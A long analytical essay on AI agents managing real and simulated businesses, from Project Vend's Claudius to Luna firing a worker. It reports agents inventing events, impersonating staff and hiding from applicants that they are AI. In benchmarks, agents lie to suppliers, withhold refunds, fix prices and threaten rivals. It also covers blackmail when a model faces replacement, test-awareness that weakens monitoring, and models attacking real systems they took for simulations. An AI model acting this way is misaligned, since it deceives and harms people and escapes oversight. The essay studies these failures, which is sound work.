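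If this is right, Claudius was playing a role when it claimed to be a person, and Anthropic wrote that Claudius seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human". Role-play can still have real effects. The well-behaved shopkeeper who found Dutch chocolate milk was also a role, and people could act on its orders. The program delivered the role-played threat in the same way as it delivered an order, and someone at Andon Labs had to read it and reply.

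### The logs and reruns that could separate the causes

Andon Labs and Anthropic could narrow down the causes considerably without a new theory. For each explanation, the table lists what the logs should contain if it is correct, and what the companies could change to test it if they restarted Claudius from a saved copy of its record.

| Possible cause | What to look for in the logs | What to change in a rerun |
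|---|---|---|
| Deception about channels and wholesalers | Messages showing that Claudius had noticed the deception before 31 March | Tell it about Slack and about Andon Labs' double role |
| The owner's identity | Whether the whole system prompt was still in place | Remove the owner's name, or repeat that it is a digital agent |
| False notes | Entries about Sarah or a contract, and whether Claudius looked them up | Delete those entries |
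| Contradiction by people | Whether each new invention directly followed a correction | Leave the false statement unanswered |
| Over-eagerness | Earlier complaints or reports on thin evidence | Use a model with less of this tendency, such as Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Drift from the assistant character | Activations, if Anthropic can reproduce them from the saved text | Hold the model near the assistant's end of the axis |

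Lu and colleagues have a method for the last of these changes, which they call activation capping. At each token, the program replaces the activations $h$ in certain layers of the network as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the activations lie towards the assistant, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. The formula changes the activations only when the value falls below $\tau$, raising it back to that minimum. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign the model a dangerous character, without making the models worse at their other tasks. If Claudius ran with this cap and still invented Sarah but never claimed to own a blazer, the two problems would have different causes.

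One rerun of each kind would prove very little, because the same model can behave differently each time. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which is about replacing the model behind an agent, counts a change in behaviour as identity drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same set-up. That would be a useful standard here. The paper also includes a version of its agent with no persona or memory of past events, and a similar version of Claudius would be a good way to test how much its name and notes mattered.

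Suppose 5 per cent of unaltered restarts ended with Claudius claiming to be human. Researchers would then need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change that halved this rate.

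## July 2025 to late 2026: AI managers with more power over people

Neither company has reported running such tests. They rebuilt the shop and kept it open. By December 2025, when Anthropic reported on the project's second phase, Claudius had named its business "Vendings and Stuff" and was managing two machines in San Francisco and shops in New York and London.

Claudius now ran on newer models and had software for recording customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its stock list showed what each item had cost, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. It could check prices and delivery times in a web browser, set itself reminders and ask customers to pay before it ordered. It still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase.

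One of the most effective changes in the second phase was instructing Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it would answer with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, prices rose and waits grew longer, but the answers were more realistic, and Anthropic summarized the lesson as "bureaucracy matters".

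Claudius also worked with other AI agents. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set it targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball. Anthropic thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, but doubts that Cash helped. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss, though partly because the staff had grown tired of asking for discounts.

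### Would the changes have prevented another Sarah?

Anthropic doesn't describe Claudius claiming to be human again or making a new threat to drop Andon Labs. But its report is a selection of stories and sales figures and doesn't mention any count of invented events, so it is only weak evidence that Claudius had stopped inventing them.

The order records are the most promising change. The quarrel of March 2025 probably started with late orders, and an agent with proper records could have checked whether it had placed them. More realistic delivery dates should also have led to fewer complaints. Neither change prevents Claudius from inventing a conversation like the one with Sarah, which it could do without a complaint to prompt it. It could also have entered the invented conversation in its new customer software, just as it had recorded an imaginary meeting in its notes.

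Human approval of purchases would not have helped, because it protects the shop's money and a threatening message costs nothing to send. A chief executive might have read Claudius's complaints before they went out, but Seymour Cash, the AI later given that job, ran on the same model and usually approved what Claudius wanted.

The newer models may have mattered more than any of this, but Anthropic replaced the models, the instructions and the tools over the same few months, and notes that the two phases had no clean boundary. It never tested any of the changes separately against the behaviour of 31 March. It also added no special safeguards against manipulation. Its charts show revenue and profit, which don't measure whether the manager still sends alarming messages.

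In the second phase, Claudius responded to shoplifting in a way uncomfortably close to its earlier threat. When an employee reported thefts, Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it did not know who they were. It then offered the employee the security job at $10 an hour.

This time Claudius was responding to something a real person had told it. But it was ready to accuse people on the word of one witness, and it seems to have needed only their names to do so. If the employee had given it names, honestly or as a prank, Claudius could have sent its demands to real colleagues on Slack.

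### Forged minutes and an impostor chief executive

Claudius was also easy to mislead about who was in charge. Before Seymour Cash took up his post, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Someone else claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back from him.

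Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Joanna Stern, who covered the trial for the paper in December 2025, reported that Seymour Cash's arrival did not end the giveaways. A colleague of hers forged a document stating that the company existed for the staff's enjoyment, along with board minutes suspending Cash's authority. The two agents discussed the documents, accepted them and made everything free again.

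The giveaways cost the AI-run shop a few hundred dollars. The same trick would be more serious if the agent managed people. Someone with a grudge could forge a complaint about a co-worker, or board minutes recording a decision to dismiss them. An agent that accepts documents because they look official could believe these forgeries as readily as Claudius believed things it had made up.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

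Andon Labs nevertheless moved its agents out of friendly offices and into businesses open to the public. One intermediate step was Bengt Betjänt, its own AI office manager. Andon Labs gave Bengt unrestricted access to a bank account and video from the office's security cameras, according to ProgKids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, which isn't a strong source. On Bengt's website, Andon Labs calls it "Head of New Business Opportunities" and lists its projects, including an assessment of whether to publish, invest in or buy a small company's games, and a game platform that Bengt built in under an hour. The site is a kind of CV, so it's poor evidence of how well Bengt did its job.

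Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood for the next agent, Luna, and gave the agent $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026, exactly one year after Claudius's blazer incident.

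Luna interviewed applicants by phone. It did not tell some of them that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post. Luna's silence had an obvious purpose, whereas nobody has found one behind Claudius's claim to be human. The applicants Luna misled were deciding whether to work for it.

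Luna wrote strict rules for employees but treated them leniently. Moneywise reports that it could view security camera images and tightened the employee handbook's phone rules after seeing an employee use a phone during a quiet hour. But it answered late arrivals with "no worries", according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, and granted days off even when this meant closing the shop. It also offered to lend an employee money.

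People disagree about how much of the shop Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when it gets stuck. Agents in these experiments have often described their own work wrongly. A reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, thought that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp its decisions. Felix Carson, one of the shop's clerks, said "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor empty. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up.

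An AI agent called Mona was put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Its instructions were to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details and ask for new tools if needed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It advertised for staff, rejected applicants it thought underqualified for speciality coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack at all hours.

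Mona made some good deals. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that a customer paid $952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, but the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode in it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

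Other mistakes inconvenienced the staff. Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery delivery service instead. One delivery came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it, a more serious disruption than the wasted time Claudius could cause in 2025.

### Emails to regulators, the police and a television network

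Unlike Claudius's emails in spring 2025, Luna's and Mona's reached outsiders, and at least some seem to have gone through a live channel.

Luna, for example, gave a phone interview to the American broadcaster NBC and explained why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Within minutes, Luna emailed NBC to admit this. "I don't know why I said that," it wrote, according to Moneywise, adding that it had a problem with making up plausible details "under conversational pressure". The speed of the email suggests nobody at Andon Labs reviewed it first.

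Luna handled the correction better than Claudius, which made up a visit when it was challenged about a phone call that never happened. Luna withdrew its claim plainly and without blaming a prank. But a claim about tea is easy to check against a stock list, and Luna had nothing to lose by dropping it. Luna's explanation of its own weakness may also be no more reliable than its explanation of the tea.

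Mona's emails to Stockholm's regulators are more troubling. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two of the café's employees in them. Claudius had pretended to be a person who didn't exist, and anybody at the fridge could see that he wasn't there. An official can't as easily check whether a real barista wrote an email signed with the barista's name, and may hold the barista responsible for any mistake in it.

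Mona also applied to the police for a permit and enclosed a sketch it had made up, according to Willison. This was probably the application for outdoor seating, since Swedish police handle permits for using public ground. An invented sketch takes up some of an official's time, and it could do more harm if the official approved it and the tables then blocked the pavement.

Mona sent suppliers emails marked "EMERGENCY". In the simulated shops of 2025, an agent that had misread a delivery date wrote to its suppliers in much the same tone. But Mona's emergencies were real, and it had caused most of them. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees.

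None of these reports describes Luna or Mona threatening a supplier or accusing anyone of a crime. Their published messages to outsiders are mostly false, careless or too numerous. That's a milder problem than an ultimatum, but the recipients had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In July 2026, Luna decided to dismiss one of the shop's workers. Andon Labs announced this in mid-August and said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human employee. Perrigo (2026) reported the story for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

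Luna had written the employee handbook six days before the hiring, according to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of a report by The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts, nobody else was on duty and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

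The complaints went beyond lateness. The worker once asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew its approval. The worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker announced a second trip to a shop, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store. Andon Labs described these incidents in a post, which *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) summarises.

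Luna did not apply its own rule because the handbook it had written had "disappeared" from its memory, as Andon Labs put it. According to TechFeed, the company considers this typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but are bad at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted. Claudius had the opposite problem in 2025, when it remembered a contract signing that had never happened.

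Andon Labs eventually stepped in and told Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook and noticed the pattern, but at first it proposed only a formal talk or a written warning. It chose dismissal only after someone at Andon Labs told it that the team had already spoken to the worker in person several times, without success. This order of events appears in a Chinese summary of TIME's article, 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), and in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

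Stan writes that Luna itself had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months. This is hard to reconcile with Luna proposing a first formal warning in July and having to hear about earlier talks from someone else. Luna's own warnings may have been informal messages, or it may have forgotten them too.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, so a human delivered it, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Luna then told the other staff. It rushed to find a replacement, recommending someone who had missed the first interview appointment and may have been underqualified.

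"An AI fired a human" is true only in a limited sense. Luna wrote the rule and chose between a warning and dismissal. But people raised the problem, sent Luna to look for the rule, asked a rather leading question, supplied the fact that changed its answer, approved the result and told the worker. Barmann's impression that the humans led Luna to the decision is fair. Andon Labs is open about this and said it had to remind Luna to act.

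Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. If they all received the same reminders, the replay shows what models decide when someone puts the question to them. It doesn't show whether any of them would have raised it after the third late arrival, which was the part Luna got wrong. (The reports don't agree on which model Luna was. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, and Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs may have switched models after the shop opened.)

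### A dismissal that people could check

Luna's case against the worker rested on events that other people could confirm. The shop had shift times and a camera, customers had found the door locked, and a co-worker told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable. Anyone with the schedule and the handbook could have reached the same conclusion. When Claudius threatened to replace its restockers in 2025, its case included a phone call and a contract signing that never happened.

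The handbook counted only "unexcused" late arrivals, so if Luna also answered this worker with "no worries", the worker could reasonably have thought Luna had excused them. Other employees said Luna had told them not to worry too much about being late, according to 凤凰网. A human manager who ignored a rule for months and then enforced it all at once would also face the objection that the worker had no fair notice. The in-person talks are the best answer to that objection, but the humans held them, not Luna.

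Luna also had to trust the person who told it those talks had taken place, and it changed its recommendation because of what they said. Andon Labs was the employer and in a position to know, so believing it was sensible. But the Journal's reporters had gained control of the earlier shop by making claims about board meetings to its agents, and a manager that can't tell a true report from a false one could dismiss the wrong person.

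The worker's main protection was that Andon Labs, not Luna, was the employer. The company formally employs everyone who works at the shop, guarantees their wages and has all the legal duties of an employer, so the worker can sue it if the dismissal was wrongful. Fortune reports that the company wrote at the launch that nobody's living depended solely on an AI's decisions, adding "For now". A human reviewer would also have had a chance to notice if Luna had acted on a false memory.

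That safeguard works only if the reviewer looks at the evidence and is willing to say no. Here Andon Labs had prompted the decision it then reviewed, so it was hardly an independent check on Luna. But it knew the facts firsthand, which a personnel department approving hundreds of AI recommendations would not.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the dismissal in its public record of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) focuses on the shop's financial losses. That is an odd choice of harm, since a shop that stays shut because a worker is late probably gains from replacing that worker.

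Co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner, so today's agents are, if anything, too soft. But he also warned that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The co-worker who spoke to Pirate Wires wasn't worried. He said the job was the easiest he had ever had, called his boss "a damn near non-entity", and was more concerned that the shop was losing money.

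### Losing money and opening the platform

His concern was justified. By mid-August the shop had $61,186 left of its $100,000. SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, found no other customers, and compared the stock of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers to unwanted Christmas gifts. The reporter had to phone Luna to buy a soft drink called Olipop, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to the extracts on Slashdot.

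The café had better sales, taking in about $4,659 in its first two weeks. By mid-May its sales had reached some $5,700, but it had spent most of its original budget of more than $21,000, The Hustle reports. Part of that went on one-off costs such as a deposit, so it isn't clear from these figures whether the café can support itself. It had passed a Swedish labour inspection by June, according to Fortune.

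In September 2026, Andon Labs announced that it would let others use Pion, the platform on which its own agents run businesses. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking and a web browser. It is currently available as a research preview with a waiting list. The company hopes to see many more experiments than it could run itself.

Renting out the tools used at Andon Market could teach everyone a good deal, but it also changes who supervises the AI. At Andon Market, people who study AI failures for a living were the legal employer, read the logs and published many of the embarrassing details. Other people who rent the tools may do none of this.

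### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

An earlier case outside Andon Labs shows what an agent can do when its operator isn't watching. In February 2026, an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code of Matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The project requires a human to understand and answer for every contribution, so Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request, which he regarded as routine.

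The agent responded by publishing a blog post about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh writes that the agent had searched through his past work and looked up personal information about him online. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and suggested that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and felt threatened by AI. It also presented some hallucinated details as fact. He saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

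The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects. Its operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that they had neither told the agent to attack him nor read the post before it was published. Shambaugh published the operator's instructions to the agent, which encouraged it to have strong opinions and to stand its ground when it believed it was right. He has only the operator's word for the rest, so a human may have played a larger part than the operator admitted.

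The case resembles the complaint Claudius made about an Andon Labs employee. In both, a person got in an agent's way over a routine matter, and the agent attacked that person's character, mixing real events with invented ones. Shambaugh had in fact closed the request, and Claudius's customers had been waiting for their orders, but the invented details made these events look like misconduct.

Claudius sent its complaint to people who knew that it made things up. Anyone could read MJ Rathbun's post, including a future employer of Shambaugh's who found it in a search and had no reason to doubt it. An apology doesn't reach everyone who read the accusation. Shambaugh could defend himself better than most people because he understood what had written the post and could publish a detailed reply. A barista or a shop assistant might not find out that the author was software.

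## 2026: calculated threats in simulation, and agents that mistook the real world for a test

While Andon Labs was opening shops and cafés, it kept testing new models in its simulated vending business, and the misconduct it found there changed. In early 2025, a Claude model threatened a supplier because the model hadn't noticed that its goods had arrived. By 2026, the best models could run the business coherently for a simulated year, and one Claude model threatened a rival to control the rival's prices.

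### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

*Vending-Bench 2*, the second version of Andon Labs' benchmark, still gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day, but the agent now has to run for a full year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Andon Labs also added difficulties inspired by its real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap what they promised for something else. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

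The system prompt calls the agent Charles Paxton, "an autonomous AI agent". Its employer is called Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius gave its own business. The agent uses a tool to stock the machine, so it has no restockers to come into conflict with. The prompt tells it to expect no help and says that its employer will judge it only on the money in its account at the end of the year. Unsold stock counted towards the score in the original benchmark but no longer does.

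These were the average final balances over five runs in late September 2026, for the top five models and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Rank | Model | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,936.76 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619.37 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047.03 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017.59 |

According to Andon Labs, the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get low prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. An agent that bargains by email with people who can't check its claims can also save money by lying.

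In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and make agreements with each other, but each gets its own score. When Andon Labs tested Claude Mythos Preview in a competition of this kind, the prompt added that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others would be shut down, according to published notes on the model's system card.

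### Lies, unpaid refunds and a captive customer

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first model whose business conduct seriously worried Andon Labs. The company, quoted in Inc. magazine, said the model was "highly motivated to win" and took concerning actions more often than earlier models. In one case, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and didn't pay it. In its review of the year, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World.

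Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought from them exclusively, at more than 500 units a month. It was actually buying from competitors too, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. The lie got it a 40 per cent discount. It also quoted rival offers for crisps, but Claude World notes that no such offers appeared in the simulation.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to fix prices. Bottled water went up to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, denied doing so. When a competitor was desperate for stock, Opus 4.6 sold it KitKats and Snickers at a large markup.

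Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model, tested by Andon Labs, as "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6. This version became a competitor's wholesaler, waited until the competitor depended on it, and then threatened to cut off the supply unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier had forgotten to bill.

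The prompt probably explains a good deal of this behavior, since an agent whose employer cares only about its balance, and may shut it down for losing, has every reason to treat the year as a game in which bluffing is allowed. But the prompt can't explain the differences between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other practices. It also earned less. Most of those practices then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan for another competitor: "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

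Claude Opus 5 was less likely to keep its cartel agreements. In a summer 2026 contest described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), it competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the three could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, more than either rival, and made threats in its business emails, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. It also invented rival bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives its average balance in this competition as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure for Opus 5 running a machine alone, so the press may have confused two tests.

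### What a threat was for

The early Mythos Preview's threat makes sense as a business move. The aim was to control the competitor's prices, and the threat gave the model leverage within the simulation because a competitor that gets its stock from one wholesaler loses sales when the wholesaler stops delivering.

Claudius had no such leverage over Andon Labs, and its threat served no evident business aim. In the published phrases, it demands only that somebody at Andon Labs answer for an employee's tone. It does not ask for faster restocking, which might have helped sales.

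The two kinds of threat need different remedies. Better records might have prevented Claudius's quarrel, but they would only have helped Mythos Preview make its threats, since an agent has to know how much stock a competitor has left to tell when the competitor can't refuse. Andon Labs could also respond to Claudius by pointing out its mistakes, an option a shopkeeper doesn't have when their only supplier makes a calculated threat to stop deliveries.

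Nobody has reported conduct of this kind from Andon Labs' real businesses. But Luna, which manages the San Francisco shop, has no rival agents to form a cartel with, and its employer reads its messages, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated misconduct would carry over to a real market.

### "Real" or "test"

In June 2025, the month it published its account of Claudius, Anthropic also published a related experiment on blackmail. It gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could write to anyone, including him. In one variant, Anthropic asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of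 those in which it said it was a test.

The model may behave well when it thinks someone is checking, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the model itself, not Anthropic, determined which runs it took for real. Some runs may have contained a clumsy detail that made the story less believable and blackmail less tempting. What a model writes about its situation also doesn't necessarily guide its actions, a problem that became much more important a year later.

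Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it, was very common by the end of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published figures on it in December. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The full study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

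The 96 per cent figure shows only that the model raised the possibility that it was in a test. It may have dismissed the idea, or behaved the same way regardless. Anthropic has a narrower measure for the same model, in which a reviewer looks inside the model for signs that awareness of a test influenced a particular choice. The reviewer found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information nobody knows how far to discount a good result. In early 2026, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, concluded that its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6 couldn't provide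 much evidence because the model so often said it was in a test. Ivanov quotes the system card's passage on this.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) separates two suspicions that people often lump together. A model may think that someone is testing its conduct and behave better than it would in real use, in which case the test will understate the danger. If it instead thinks that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt, it may behave worse, and the test will then exaggerate the danger.

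In the simulated vending business, an agent that believes its suppliers are computer programs may lie to them more freely than it would to a person, and one that suspects an ethics test may pay refunds it would otherwise withhold. Andon Labs' results are good evidence that these models know how to run a cartel and will sometimes do so under pressure to earn, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do it to real shopkeepers. A model that excuses its behaviour on the grounds that nothing is real can also cause harm if it is mistaken, and in 2026 several models misjudged what was real.

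### Told that the internet was a simulation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

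All four incidents happened in exercises in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal for such tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

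In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic reran the incident with clearer signs that the network was real, Mythos 5 more often admitted that people might come to harm, but its actions hardly changed. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

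Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It considers the incidents serious and worse than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of misconduct. The models never tried to hide what they had done or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

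Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, not a simulation, but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually kept going.

AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and called the people it was deceiving "personas".

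Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed that run with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually responded, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. But when it simply resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested showed a milder mismatch between their answers and their actions.

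Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. They are not confident that this is progress, because the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs.

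### Project Vend in reverse

Claudius had mistaken a contained channel for a live one, whereas the security models' instructions described a live network as closed.

| Setting | What the agent had reason to believe | What its tools reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius's email, 2025 | Its messages went to real outsiders | Andon Labs |
| Andon Labs' shop and café, 2026 | It was running a real business | Real staff, suppliers and officials |
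| A security exercise as designed | The network was simulated | A simulated network |
| The incidents Anthropic disclosed, 2026 | The network was simulated | The real internet |

Claudius apparently expected someone to read its messages to security. This mistaken belief about its email made it a better test subject. The security models were also wrong about what was real, but they mistook the real world for a test, which removed a reason for restraint when they needed one.

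Claudius and Mythos 5 both held on to a convenient story despite evidence against it. Mythos 5, for instance, decided that a software project must belong to an AI because it contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, though many human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's bad arguments always favoured carrying on with the task, while what Claudius made up on 31 March mostly favoured its side of a quarrel.

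Training may help explain why Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation. Models practise many of their skills on imitation websites and machines, where they would be right to think that nothing is real. Anthropic suspects that this biases them towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. It found that Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes. Anthropic did not identify a single root cause.

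### Two separate checks

Anyone testing an agent needs to know both what its tools can reach and what it believes about its setting, and knowing one doesn't establish the other. Andon Labs knew that Claudius's email was contained. In the 2026 incidents, the prompt described the network as closed, and everyone involved seems to have assumed that it was.

It is easier to check what a tool can reach. Before a run, an engineer can try to contact an outside address from inside the test environment, and an ordinary program can repeat the attempt while the agent works. Neither check relies on the agent's own account, which can mislead the system monitoring it if the agent is mistaken. When Anthropic had one of its monitors review the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When it was shown the actions without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per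 cent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

An agent's beliefs are harder to check. Asking the agent helps, but Mythos 5 gave the right answer and attacked anyway. A better method is to keep the agent's tools the same, change what it has reason to believe, and see whether it acts differently. The experimenters could restart Claudius from the morning of 1 April many times, telling it in half the runs that its email reaches only Andon Labs. If it wrote to security equally often in both halves, the emails would look less like an attempt to get help and more like part of the story it was telling.

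The other half of that experiment relied on Claudius believing for a month that Andon Labs was several different wholesalers, which might not work with current models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often. In the exercises they invented, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

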